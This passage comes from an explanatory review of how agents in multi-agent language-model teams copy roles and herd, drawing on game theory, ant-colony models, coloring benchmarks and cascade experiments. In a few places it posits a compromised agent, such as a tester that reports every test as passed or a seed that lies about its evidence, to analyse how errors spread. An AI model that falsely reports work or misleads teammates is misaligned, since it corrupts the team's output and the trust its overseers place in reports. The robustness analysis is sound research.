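The researchers also looked for content that spread between agents and found 10,323 cascades. About 97% were shared text, and a two-word match could be enough to count, so many of the agents may have written the same phrase independently. The researchers classified only six cascades as behavioral. Even that number is uncertain, because they relied on keywords for the community where each cascade began and didn't check whether agents had changed what they did.

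### Does a role name change the work?

If an agent copies only the name of its neighbor's job, the team may lose very little. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, had GPT-4o-mini write machine-learning programs for five datasets. They told it that it was a data scientist, a researcher, a data analyst or an engineer, or gave it no role. The titles made almost no difference. For a dataset from Yelp, the programs scored 41.9 out of 100 with no title and 41.9 with each of the four titles. (The score, F1, combines how many of a program's labels are correct with how many of the true cases it finds.)

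Instructions made a large difference. Adding a step-by-step procedure based on expert practice raised the Yelp score to 96 without a title and 100 with one. Giving the model a tool that described the data, but no procedure, helped on one dataset and hurt on another. In a team, an agent that copies a job may therefore need to pick up the job's instructions and tools before its work changes much.

The test was limited to one small model working alone, one run per configuration, and four titles that all suit someone who analyzes data. "Builder" and "reviewer" describe more obviously different work. Still, the result is consistent with the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, in which the labels Leader and Follower had no effect until the prompt explained how to turn a label into a share of the task.

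Full role prompts do change behavior. *Beyond Division of Labor* tested teams of three agents, all running the same model, on competition mathematics. A Planner broke down the problem, an Executor worked it out, and a Reviewer checked the answer. The researchers then replaced the three role prompts with a single prompt telling every agent to continue the work and give its best current answer. They measured how often all three agents gave their own final answer in the first round, which would mean each was acting as a solver.

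This happened in at most 12% of first rounds with role prompts and at least 85% without them, for all three models tested. The Planner changed most. Its role prompt had forbidden it to give a final answer, so much of the separation between jobs came from that one prohibition. However, the change was this large partly because the new prompt asked every agent for an answer.

When the agents lost their division of labor, the accuracy of the first answer stayed about the same for two models and rose by five percentage points for the third. Accuracy did not fall in this team because one model can solve the whole problem. Agents all taking on the same job would do more harm in a team that needs four agents to build different parts of a program.

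Roles mattered more after a wrong answer. The Reviewer decided when the team could submit an answer, and each failed submission returned a hint. Reviewers with role prompts often withheld approval, so their teams got fewer hints and recovered less often. In one test, the researchers kept the role prompts but submitted an answer every round, and the share of failed attempts that teams eventually corrected rose from 19.8% to 61.3%.

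The harm from a copied role therefore depends partly on the powers that come with it. A builder that starts reviewing leaves the team with one fewer builder. If every reviewer can block a submission, the extra reviewer may also delay everyone else.

The researchers also tried enforcing the roles through message formats. The Planner had to fill in a form with no space for an answer, but it could still do the calculations. A model judged a sample of the first rounds and found no real division of labor in 7% to 19% of them. Between 8% and 17% of runs never finished, because agents kept producing messages that broke the format.

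### When copying is more likely

Agents that see another agent's work can either repeat it or specialize. In the mathematics teams without roles, the Executor saw the Planner's solution and largely repeated its calculations. Dochkina's sequential agents also saw earlier work, but looked for something to add. Differences in the prompts probably explain much of this. The mathematics agents were all asked for their best answer to the same problem, while Dochkina's agents had to name a role for themselves and could sit out.

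The evidence suggests that agents are most likely to divide the work when they choose in turn, see what others have finished, and have a reason to avoid duplicating it. Using different models, distinct names and instructions tied to each job should also help. Agents that choose at the same time may still crowd into one job because their choices are correlated.

Copying seems more likely when only a prompt the agent read long ago sets its role, and most of what it has read since comes from agents in another role. It may also be more likely when agents see which jobs are popular but not what work remains. This would resemble herding, where people or agents treat a high popularity count as a sign of quality. None of these experiments measured how often an agent takes a job because its neighbor holds it, so anyone modeling role copying has to assume that probability.

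Suppose a builder in the 12-agent software team takes up testing by mistake, leaving 3 builders, 5 testers and 4 reviewers. A reviewer that has finished its work and can see the unbuilt parts of the program would probably start building, which would fix the shortage of builders. If it had instead spent the last ten turns exchanging messages with two testers, and its prompt asked only what it wanted to do next, it would be more likely to become the sixth tester.

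## Copying a job compared with copying an opinion

Most experiments on influence between language-model agents concern opinions, such as whether a program is safe or how good a résumé is. A team usually wants its members to agree on these, and copying helps them agree, though they may agree on something false. But a team whose 12 agents all become testers fails, even if testing was a sensible job for the first one. Results about how opinions spread therefore don't carry over directly to jobs.

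### Games that reward matching and games that reward differing

In a **coordination game**, an agent does better by making the same choice as its neighbors. In an **anti-coordination game**, it does better by making a different one. For two agents and two jobs, these are the points an agent earns when matching pays:

| | Neighbor builds | Neighbor tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent builds** | 1 | 0 |
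| **Agent tests** | 0 | 1 |

When differing pays, the points are the other way round:

| | Neighbor builds | Neighbor tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent builds** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent tests** | 1 | 0 |

An agent adds up its points from all its neighbors. *Symbiosis as a systemic catalyst and the impossibility of coalitions* (2026) defines an agent's anti-coordination payoff as the number of neighbors with a different color than its own, where a color can stand for a job.

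Suppose the three-job team of 12 forms a complete network, so that each agent compares itself with 11 others. The team's total points then depend only on its role mix:

| Builders, testers, reviewers | Total if matching pays | Total if differing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 36 | 96 |
| 3, 5, 4 | 38 | 94 |
| 2, 6, 4 | 44 | 88 |
| 0, 12, 0 | 132 | 0 |

The first mistaken tester and the builder that copies it each raise the total score in the game that rewards matching and lower it in the game that rewards differing. With 3 builders and 5 testers, a tester earns 4 points and a builder 2 in the matching game, so builders have a reason to follow the mistake. In the differing game, a tester earns 7 and a builder 9, so testers have a reason to undo it. Most real teams play both games at once, since builders and testers have to agree on what the program should do while doing different work on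 it.

Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik (2010) compared the two games directly in *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus*. They linked 36 students by computer in 18 networks and set two tasks on each network. In one task everyone had to choose the same color, and in the other everyone had to choose a color that none of their neighbors had. Students saw only their neighbors' colors and had three minutes.

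The networks began as a chain of six tight groups of six, and the researchers replaced a growing share of the links with random ones, many of them long-distance. As they did, the students became faster at agreeing but slower at differing from their neighbors. The students solved nearly every task, so the new links affected their speed. The two tasks used different numbers of colors, so their times can't safely be compared with each other, but the opposite trends are clear. A change to the network that helps a team agree on a plan could therefore make it harder for the team to divide the work.

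Theorems about agreement also don't cover teams whose members need to differ. For example, *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (2026) proves that when every agent has the same number of links, adding links raises the long-run chance that a coordinating team settles on the best common choice. Even when agreement is the goal, copying doesn't always produce it. In *Counting Strict Gridlock on Graphs*, Jones and Winkeler (2026) study agents that adopt the most common choice among their neighbors. These agents can get stuck in groups that agree internally but not with one another, though this can't happen in a complete network.

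### Copying the common job or the successful one

So far, copying has meant adopting a job because neighbors hold it. An agent could instead copy a neighbor because it is doing well. This second rule can correct a role error when agents in a crowded job are visibly doing worse.

Suppose each of the three jobs earns 12 points a round, split equally among the agents doing it. With four agents in each job, everyone gets 3 points. After one builder switches to testing by mistake, the 3 builders get 4 points each, the 5 testers get 2.4 and the 4 reviewers still get 3.

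If agents copy a random teammate, pay doesn't affect their choices. On average, as many testers move to building as builders move to testing, so nothing pulls the team back to the right mix, and everyone eventually ends up in the same job by chance. If agents follow the majority, the extra tester makes others more likely to choose testing.

Under **proportional imitation**, an agent looks at a random neighbor and copies it only if that neighbor earned more, with a higher probability when the gap is larger. Testers earn the least in this team, so nobody copies them, including the extra one. The relative size of the flow between two jobs is the number of agents in one, times the number in the other, times the gap in pay. This gives 24 from testing to building, 12 from testing to reviewing and 12 from reviewing to building. On average, reviewing gains as many agents as it loses, so the net movement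 is from testing to building.

The correction depends on agents seeing the right rewards at the right time. If they see only who holds which job, they may take popularity as a sign of success and go back to copying the common job. If the whole team shares one score, every agent gets the same reward, so none has a reason to switch jobs. Many systems use a shared score, including the pairs of models that Cao and colleagues trained on the final answer alone.

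Delay makes the team overshoot. Suppose one agent moves each round from the job with the lowest reward to the job with the highest, but the reward figures are one round out of date. The team correctly goes from 5 testers to 4. The next agent still sees the old figures and leaves too, which makes 3. Once the figures show a shortage of testers, agents start moving back and overshoot again, so the number of testers swings between 3 and 5 indefinitely.

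Copying the agents with the highest rewards can also spread errors faster, because a compromised tester that reports every test as passed may look more successful than an honest one. No form of copying can bring back a job that no agent holds, however high its reward would be.

### Needed jobs that pay less

In the example above, a shortage raises the reward for the job that needs more agents. Some useful jobs are never well rewarded, because everyone nearby benefits but only the agent doing the work gives up points. Cimini (2017) analyzes this case in *Evolutionary network games*, using the best-shot game. Suppose the job is reviewing. An agent gets 1 point if it or any neighbor reviews, but a reviewer loses c points, where c is between 0 and 1. A reviewer therefore ends up with 1 − c points, while a neighbor that doesn't review gets 1.

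Under proportional imitation, reviewers sometimes copy the neighbors that don't review, but those neighbors never copy the reviewers. If a fraction q of the agents updates each round, the share of reviewers, ρ, changes at the rate

dρ/dt = −q × c × ρ(1 − ρ)

This is always negative unless everyone or no one reviews. Suppose a third of the agents review at the start, the cost is 0.5, and a tenth of the agents update each round. The share of reviewers falls to about 4% after 50 rounds and keeps falling toward zero. Once no reviewers are left, every agent gets nothing. Any of them would gain by starting to review, but they have no reviewer to copy. Cimini also let agents sometimes copy a neighbor with a lower payoff by mistake. These mistakes didn't change the final outcome unless they were frequent enough to outweigh the cost, in which case every agent became a reviewer.

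The calculation treats every agent as if it met an average neighbor, so a real network of 12 agents would behave less smoothly. Under the same analysis, imitators in a coordination game settle on one common choice, which is a stable outcome in that game.

Agents do better in the best-shot game if they use **best response**, which means choosing the job with the highest payoff given what their neighbors did last. An agent with no reviewer nearby starts reviewing, and one whose neighbor already reviews leaves it to that neighbor. Cimini finds that this leads to a stable mix of reviewers and others. An imitator compares its own payoff with one neighbor's, while an agent using best response doesn't need to see anyone else's payoff but has to know what all its neighbors are doing and what each job would be worth to it.

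Fu and Ramazi (2020), in *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations*, show that imitators may never settle. In their model, agents choose between two actions and may have different payoff tables. At every step, a random agent copies the action of the highest earner in the whole population. The population always settles if all the agents have coordination tables, but it can fluctuate forever if some have anti-coordination tables. In one example with 100 agents and four different tables, one run settled after 59 steps. In other runs from the same start, the number of agents choosing one of the actions kept swinging between 37 and 63.

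The actions in this model fluctuate because the agents earn different amounts from the same action. The links between agents aren't the cause, since every agent sees every other. Agents built on different models might also earn different amounts from the same action. In a team of such agents, a role error might persist without taking over, and the mix of roles would keep changing.

### How insect colonies divide work

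Ant colonies divide their work without a manager, and researchers have built several models of how they might do it. These models describe insects, not language models, but they isolate rules that an AI team could also use.

Chen, García and Meyer (2017), in *Social learning in a simple task allocation game*, model a colony with two tasks, cooling the nest and foraging for food. Each worker has its own probability of choosing each task. If a share s of the colony's effort goes to cooling, the benefit to each worker is

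4s(1 − s) × b(1 − s)

where b is the reward for foraging. The first part measures how well the colony controls its temperature and the second how much food it gathers. The benefit is b/2 when the effort is evenly split, and it is zero if all the workers cool the nest or all of them forage. Workers also pay a cost for each task.

The researchers compared three ways of learning:

- When workers copied successful colony members, the colony ended up with specialists or generalists depending on the costs, and it failed when foraging was too expensive.
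- When workers learned only from their own experience, keeping a change if it paid, they mostly became specialists.
- When successful workers sent out signals recruiting others to their task, the colony mostly ended up with generalists, which split their time between the tasks.

Recruitment is a form of push copying, and here it made workers more alike. Generalists can still do the right amount of each task on average, so this isn't necessarily bad for the colony. But 12 generalists that each pick one of two tasks at random will split six and six only 23% of the time, while 12 specialists can keep that split steady. Letting successful agents recruit is probably risky for a team that depends on each agent keeping its own job.

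In *Stochastic spatial model for the division of labor in social insects*, Arcuri and Lanchier (2016) reverse the copying rule. A worker that wants to change looks at a random neighbor and takes whichever of two tasks the neighbor is not doing. The tasks are equally important, but one is more tiring, so workers try to leave it more often. Occasionally a worker switches without looking at anyone.

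Suppose workers try to leave the tiring task four times as often as the easy one. Without any links, 80% end up in the easy task. In a complete network of 12, this falls to about 65%, as long as workers almost always look at a neighbor before switching. In a ring of 12, it falls to 50%, which is the ideal. The two tasks can alternate around a ring with an even number of workers, so that every worker does a different task from both neighbors. In a complete network, a worker learns little about what the rest are doing by looking at one random neighbor.

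This rule tends to restore the balance between tasks after an error. If the ring alternates perfectly and one worker switches to the wrong task, the split becomes 7 to 5. If that worker is the next to update, it sees that both neighbors are doing its new task and switches back. If one of its neighbors updates first, that neighbor may switch instead, which returns the split to 6 to 6 but spreads the disturbance along the ring. The star is a poor network for this rule because the 11 outer workers see only the hub and all tend to take the task it isn't doing.

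Other models leave out copying. In a **response-threshold model**, an ant starts a task when a signal of unmet need, such as the smell of hungry larvae, exceeds the ant's own threshold. The most sensitive ants start first, and their work weakens the signal, so the others don't take up the task.

Dornhaus, Lynch and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Stabilizing Task Allocation In Spite of Noise*, show that a signal of demand can be enough even when all the ants are identical and never communicate. Each ant senses either a lack or an overload of workers at each task, and the signal is noisy. If a task is short by x workers, the chance that an ant senses a lack is

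1 / (1 + e<sup>−λx</sup>)

where λ sets how sharp the signal is. With λ = 1, an ant has a 73% chance of noticing that one worker is missing and a 98% chance if four are missing. When the number is exactly right, the signal is a coin toss.

An idle ant joins a task only if two readings both show a lack of workers, and a working ant leaves, with a small probability, only if both show an overload. The probability has to be small because many ants get the same reading at once, and if they all left, the overload would turn into a shortage. The colony reaches nearly the right number of workers at each task from any starting arrangement. Small swings around that number never stop, and the researchers prove that ants with limited memory can't avoid them.

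An ant in the wrong task can't mislead the others by example in this model, because no ant looks at what another is doing. It affects them only through the demand signal, which causes some ant to leave the crowded task. The proof assumes that the colony needs at most half its ants at any time, so it doesn't cover a team of 12 in which everyone has to work. A designer would also have to choose a signal that tracks unfinished work, such as a list of untested functions, because a count of agents labeled "tester" wouldn't show unmet demand if a compromised tester did no testing.

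### Language-model agents that must differ from their neighbors

Researchers have used graph coloring problems to test whether language-model agents can choose differently from their neighbors. Each agent must pick a color that none of its neighbors has. This resembles choosing jobs, but a valid coloring can still have the wrong mix of roles. For example, a ring of 12 agents that alternates between builders and testers is validly colored but has no reviewers.

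In *AGENTSNET*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe coloring as a form of role assignment. They tested ten models on networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents. The agents exchanged messages with their neighbors for several rounds, and then each named a color. The number of colors was one more than the largest number of neighbors any agent had, so agents choosing one at a time could always have found a color no neighbor had taken. The same models also did a consensus task, in which all the agents had to name the same number, 0 or 1. A run counted as solved only if every agent got it right.

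| Model | Coloring solved | Consensus solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 22% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5% | 99% |

All ten models did better at agreeing than at differing. This may be partly because the consensus task is easy, since identical agents that all favor 0 would pass without exchanging a message. But in a separate test of Gemini 2.0 Flash on networks of 20 to 100 agents, coloring was often easier than consensus on the smaller networks, and at 100 agents the model solved almost nothing. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher.

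Agents in the transcripts generally accepted what their neighbors told them, including mistakes about the network and poor strategies, which could spread a role error. But some also noticed when two other agents had chosen the same color and helped them fix it, which could stop such an error.

In *LoopBench*, Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues (2025) studied a harder case, in which agents couldn't exchange messages and saw only their neighbors' past and present colors. The agents formed rings of 3, 5 or 11 and had two colors to choose from. Two colors can't alternate perfectly around an odd ring, so the best possible result is one clash, where two neighbors share a color. All the agents started with the same color and moved at the same time. If they all respond to the clash by switching, they fall into the symmetry trap again because their colors still match.

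The researchers scored each run from 0, for no improvement from the start, to 100, for the fewest possible clashes throughout. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored between 58 and 73, and the much smaller GPT-4.1 Nano scored below 5. A simple program that reconsidered its color only 30% of the time scored between 75 and 83. Reconsidering less often helps in the ring of three, for example, because the agents escape as soon as one or two of them switch and the rest don't, which has a 63% chance of happening in the first round.

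The o3 agents' private notes show how they got out. Several began with a rule to avoid their neighbors' colors, then added a rule to wait a turn before switching. In small further tests on the ring of three, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 also reached a single clash. A GPT-5.1 agent proposed that the agent with the lowest ID number should be the one to switch. Such rules can also be passed to other models. The smaller o3-mini had always failed on this ring, but it succeeded in two of three trials when the researchers put o3's final notes in its prompt.

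In *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested instructions more systematically on 15 networks of 16 agents. They gave the agents parts of a standard coloring algorithm, in which each agent proposes a color, settles clashes by a tie-break, and then commits. Their error score rises with the number of clashing links, from 0.69 for one clash to 1.61 for two and 2.30 for three.

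With no guidance, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error of 1.99. Code-like instructions for the separate steps reduced this to 0.34, and plain-language ones reduced it to 0.55. Giving it the complete algorithm helped less, reducing the error to 0.76. With only three colors available, the best guidance reduced the error from 2.35 to 1.56, so agents still clashed often. Guidance also helped the small Llama model but made little difference to the small Qwen one, and neither solved every network. Instructions on how to divide the work seem to help only models that can follow them.

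### People solving the same problem

People are often good at coloring, but their success depends on the network. Kearns, Suri and Montfort (2006), in *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks*, gave groups of 38 students five minutes to color a network, and the groups solved 31 of 38 problems. Six of the seven failures were on networks with several hubs, which formed because each person added linked mostly to those already well connected. Hubs don't always cause trouble, though, as groups were fastest on a ring with two highly connected leaders, averaging 41 seconds compared with 144 on a plain ring.

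How well a network works can depend on how its members choose. Letting students see the whole network helped on the rings but hurt on the networks with many hubs, where all four attempts with a full view failed. The ring networks' order of difficulty was reversed for a simple computer rule that recolored one clashing position at a time. The rule needed 378 color changes on the plain ring and 8,797 on the ring with leaders.

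Kearns and colleagues found that adding long-distance links to a ring made coloring faster, while Judd and colleagues found that long-distance links made it slower. But the first study added links and made sure that two colors were still enough, whereas the second replaced links within tight groups.

A few random choices can help a group whose members need to choose differently from their neighbors. For *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) recruited 4,000 people online to color networks of 20 positions with three colors so that no neighbors matched. All-human groups solved 20 of 30 games, with a median time of 232 seconds. In other games, simple programs took the three best-connected positions. They usually chose the color with the fewest clashes but picked at random 10% of the time. These groups solved 17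 of 20 games, with a median time of 103 seconds.

The randomness helped because groups often got stuck where every player had made the best choice available but a clash remained, and somebody had to make things briefly worse to resolve it. Programs with no randomness, or with 30%, gave no clear improvement, and neither did programs in less connected positions. Since only one of the nine combinations worked, the exact benefit is uncertain. But Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021), in *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*, also found that random choices help short-sighted artificial agents solve coloring problems. An occasional agent in the wrong job may therefore help a team, provided it is free to move again.

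Shirado and Christakis also tried fixing the three best-connected positions at colors taken from a known solution, and this worked about as well as the slightly random programs. So an agent that never changes its job can help the others find theirs, if whoever placed it knew a solution.

Ordinary coloring is stricter than most teams need, since a builder can usually work beside another builder. Erikson and Shirado relax it in their simulations for *Networks, Property, and the Division of Labor*. As Jones and Winkeler describe the simulations, an agent may share a color with its neighbors as long as it is next to every available color. Agents still had trouble dividing the work, particularly when they chose too many specialties, and limits on specializing made it easier. A short list of jobs may therefore work better than letting agents invent their own, as Dochkina's agents did. But this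 version still doesn't check how many agents hold each role, so a complete network of 2 builders, 8 testers and 2 reviewers would pass.

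## Herding when each agent learns from those before it

Copying can be reasonable when the same job is right for every agent and none of them is sure which job that is. But if they all rely on each other's choices, nearly all of them can end up in the wrong job, even when their combined information was enough to find the right one.

Two papers from 1992 explained how this happens. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing, one after another, between two neighboring restaurants. Before the tips are considered, restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one and restaurant B has a 49% chance. Each person has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favor B, but the one person whose tip favors A chooses first and goes to A.

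The second person has a tip for B, which cancels out the first person's tip for A, so she also goes to A because of its small initial advantage. She would have gone there whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 people end up at A. If the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have known of two tips for B, the second person's and her own, and gone to B.

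### The premises of the model

The second paper, by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, has a version with two options that is easy to apply to jobs. It has six premises:

- One of the two jobs is right for every agent, and at the start each is equally likely to be the right one.
- The agents choose one at a time in a fixed order. They can't wait, and they can't change jobs later.
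- Each agent has a private clue that points to the right job with probability p, which is more than one half. One agent's clue is no more likely to be wrong because another's is.
- Each agent sees every earlier choice but none of the clues behind those choices.
- Each agent wants only to hold the right job. It weighs the evidence correctly and knows that the others do too.
- An agent whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

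An **information cascade** begins when an agent's best choice no longer depends on its own clue. Later agents then learn nothing from its choice, so they make the same choice and form a herd. An information cascade differs from a cascade of role errors because the herd may have settled on the right job.

Banerjee's full model has a continuous range of options, only one of which gives any reward, and some people get no clue about which one it is. His tie-breaking rules make herding as unlikely as possible, but herds still form. In most models with a continuous range of options, they don't. As Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, small differences in people's beliefs then lead to small differences in their actions, so later people keep learning. Agents choosing jobs usually can't show doubt this way, because each agent either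 tests or builds.

The first premise holds for the two-role team, where everyone should hold role A, but not for the three-job team of 12, where the right job depends on how many agents already hold it. The model also assumes that agents see the whole history of choices. Agents that see only their neighbors' current roles have less information.

### A worked example with two jobs

Suppose job A is right, job B is wrong, and each clue is right with probability 0.7.

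The first agent has only its clue, so it chooses A 70% of the time. The second agent can work out the first agent's clue from its choice. If its own clue agrees, it makes the same choice, and if not, it tosses a coin. After two agents there are three possibilities:

- Both chose A: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595
- Both chose B: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195
- They chose differently: 1 − 0.595 − 0.195 = 0.21

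If the first two agents both chose B, the third knows that the first had a clue for B and that the second probably did too. A single clue for A can't outweigh that, so the third agent chooses B whatever its own clue is. The fourth agent learns nothing from the third's choice, so it also chooses B, as does every agent after it. If the first two agents chose differently, their clues cancel out, and the third chooses as if it were the first.

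The chance w of a herd on the wrong job is therefore the chance that the first two agents start one, plus the chance that they split and a later pair starts one:

w = 0.195 + 0.21w, so w = 0.195 / 0.79 ≈ 0.247

The herd settles on the wrong job about 25% of the time, compared with 30% for an agent choosing alone, so seeing earlier choices helps only a little. Herds also form quickly. The chance that ten agents choose without starting one is 0.21<sup>5</sup>, or about 1 in 2,400. In a wrong herd, an average of seven out of ten followers have a clue that points to the right job and would have chosen it alone.

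### One wrong agent at the front

Now suppose that the first agent is a seed that holds job B whatever its clue, and that nobody knows this. The second agent treats the seed's choice as honest evidence. It chooses B if its own clue is wrong, and half the time if its clue is right:

0.3 + 0.7 × ½ = 0.65

A wrong herd then begins immediately. In the other 35% of cases, the second agent chooses A, the two choices cancel out, and the third agent starts again with the usual 24.7% risk:

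0.65 + 0.35 × 0.247 ≈ 0.74

A wrong first agent therefore raises the chance of a wrong herd from about 25% to about 74%. The rerun test compares this seeded team with one whose first agent always starts in A. The comparison team herds on B only about 4% of the time (0.15 × 0.247), so the seed causes nearly all the wrong herds in the seeded team. A compromised seed has the same effect as a mistaken one because agents in this model never change jobs.

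A seed does less harm if it chooses later. It leads to a wrong herd 47% of the time in second place, 35% in third, and 29% in fourth. By then, a herd on the right job has often formed. These figures assume, as Bikhchandani and colleagues do, that agents ignore a choice that goes against a herd that has already formed.

Better clues offer little protection against a seed. If clues are right 90% of the time instead of 70%, the risk of a wrong herd falls from 25% to 6% without a seed, but only from 74% to 58% with a seed in first place. Each agent assumes that the first agent's clue was as good as its own, so it still tosses a coin when the two conflict.

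### Revealing clues and discounting the first agent

The table shows the chance that the twelfth agent takes the wrong job under different rules when each clue is right 70% of the time.

| Rule | All agents honest | First agent is a seed in the wrong job |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin at ties | 25% | 74% |
| Follow own clue at ties | 16% | 41% |
| Second and third agents choose without seeing anyone | 18% | 42% |
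| Everyone ignores the first agent | 25% | 25% |
| Every agent reveals its clue | 8% | 14% |

Revealing clues helps most, because later agents can then see the clues of those who joined a herd. The 14% figure assumes that the seed lies and reports a clue for B. The twelfth agent then weighs this false clue against 11 honest ones, including its own. It is always wrong if five or fewer of the honest clues are right, and wrong half the time if exactly six are, so its chance of error is 0.078 + 0.066, or about 14%. But the second agent has only the false clue and its own, so it is still wrong 65% of the time. In a software team, an agent could reveal its clue by posting the test results that led it to choose its job, instead of only the job's name.

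Following one's own clue at ties helps because later agents can then infer more about that clue from the choice. The 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues finds a similar benefit in overconfidence. A second agent that slightly overrates its own clue never breaks a tie at random, so its choice reveals its clue and everyone after it decides better on average. Letting a few agents choose before they see anyone else's choice helps for a similar reason. Banerjee shows that people who don't yet know their place in line may all prefer such a rule.

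If later agents ignore the first agent, a seed in first place does no harm. Late agents do no worse on average, because the second agent then acts as the first. But this wastes the first agent's information, and an attacker that knows the rule can plant the seed in second place.

The opposite mistake is to trust the first agent more than the rest. If the others believe its clue is even slightly better than theirs, the second agent always follows the first, and a seed in first place misleads the whole team every time. This could happen if the first agent is the team leader or runs on the strongest model. The review mentions a remedy from the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, where judges voted in reverse order of seniority so the senior judges wouldn't sway the others.

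A herd can also break easily, however long it has lasted, because it rests on only one or two clues. If a public test result favors A, an agent whose own clue also favors A has enough evidence to leave a herd on B, even if the result is only as reliable as one agent's clue. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) calculated the effect over 1,000 choices when private clues are 75% reliable. Without public information, the herd is right 81% of the time. An average of one public clue per 1,000 choices raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%.

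### How much language models trust their own clues

*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that language-model agents form information cascades if they choose in sequence and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for weighing evidence. The proof does not establish whether real models weigh evidence this way.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) of the Federal Reserve had four AI models repeat a trading experiment that an earlier study ran with 32 finance professionals. Each trader had a private signal about an asset's value and could see past trades. The models followed their private signal in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the setup, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Information cascades affected 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the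 professionals'. When the models ignored their signal, they traded against the crowd.

The models followed their own signals even when the trading history was better evidence. When Hansen and Lee then explained how to make the most profitable choice, the models sometimes set their signals aside but still tended not to join a herd. In the job example, such agents would behave more like those that follow their own clue at ties.

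But models may give less weight to their own judgment when they don't receive a clearly labeled clue. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) contrasts the Federal Reserve experiment with another study, in which models copied analysts' ratings from their prompts. An agent choosing a job usually has to form its own view from the task description, as the agents in the next experiment had to judge songs for themselves.

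### The Music Lab experiment with people and with models

In 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts published an experiment called Music Lab, in which people listened to unfamiliar songs and could download the ones they liked. The researchers divided participants into nine separate "worlds" with the same 48 songs. In eight worlds, participants saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song, while those in the ninth saw nothing about others' choices. Different worlds produced different hits because songs that were popular early attracted more downloads, so quality alone did not decide success.

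Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated the design with AI agents in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (October 2026). They tested 13 models, five of which reasoned before answering, and gave each agent a persona with an age, a country and favorite music genres. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each recommendation added one to that song's count before the next agent started.

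Each model had 17 worlds:

- One independent world of 1,440 agents, which saw the titles in random order with no counts.
- Eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents each, which saw the counts but still had the titles in random order.
- Eight strong-influence worlds of 720 agents each, which saw the counts and had the most recommended songs at the top.

This made 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total. The researchers treated the recommendations each model's agents made in the independent world, where there was no influence, as a song's intrinsic appeal.

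**Divergence** measures how far an influence world moved from the independent one. If p is a song's share of recommendations in the influence world and q is its share in the independent world, the divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all songs. It is zero when the shares match. With two songs, a change from an even split to 90–10 gives about 0.37.

Every model diverged significantly at both levels of influence. The average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Models that didn't reason diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, diverged more than eight times as far as GPT-5.

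**Unpredictability** measures how much a song's share differs between two worlds with the same model and the same kind of influence, averaged over all songs and pairs of worlds. It was near zero without influence. With influence, models that didn't reason were more than twice as unpredictable as people, while reasoning models were only slightly more unpredictable than people, though three of them (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence.

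### The power of the first 30 agents

The researchers also correlated songs' shares among the first 30 agents in each world with their shares among all later agents. The table shows this correlation beside the one between influence worlds and the independent world. A value of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Population and influence | First 30 with later agents | Independent world with influence worlds |
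|---|---|---|
| People, weak | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| People, strong | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning models, weak | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Reasoning models, strong | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Other models, weak | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Other models, strong | 0.93 | 0.34 |

For all 13 models under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted the later results better than the songs' intrinsic appeal did. Under weak influence, this was true of every model except GPT-5. For Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the later results had a correlation of 0.998 with the early choices and 0.118 with intrinsic appeal, so the first 4% of agents almost completely determined which songs won.

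Agents running on one model tend to like the same songs, so the correlations with the first 30 agents would be fairly high even without copying. But if shared taste explained everything, the independent world should have predicted the results at least as well as those 30 agents did, since it measured that taste with far more agents.

### Popularity that doesn't correct itself

A herd can correct itself if later participants increasingly choose songs that people or agents like independently. To test this, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the independent ranking. In the human data, the later half was closer to that ranking than the earlier half in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.633 to 0.773 under weak influence and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence.

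The models showed no such consistent improvement. Some worlds moved toward the independent ranking and others away from it, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. The researchers note that correction might still happen over a longer run.

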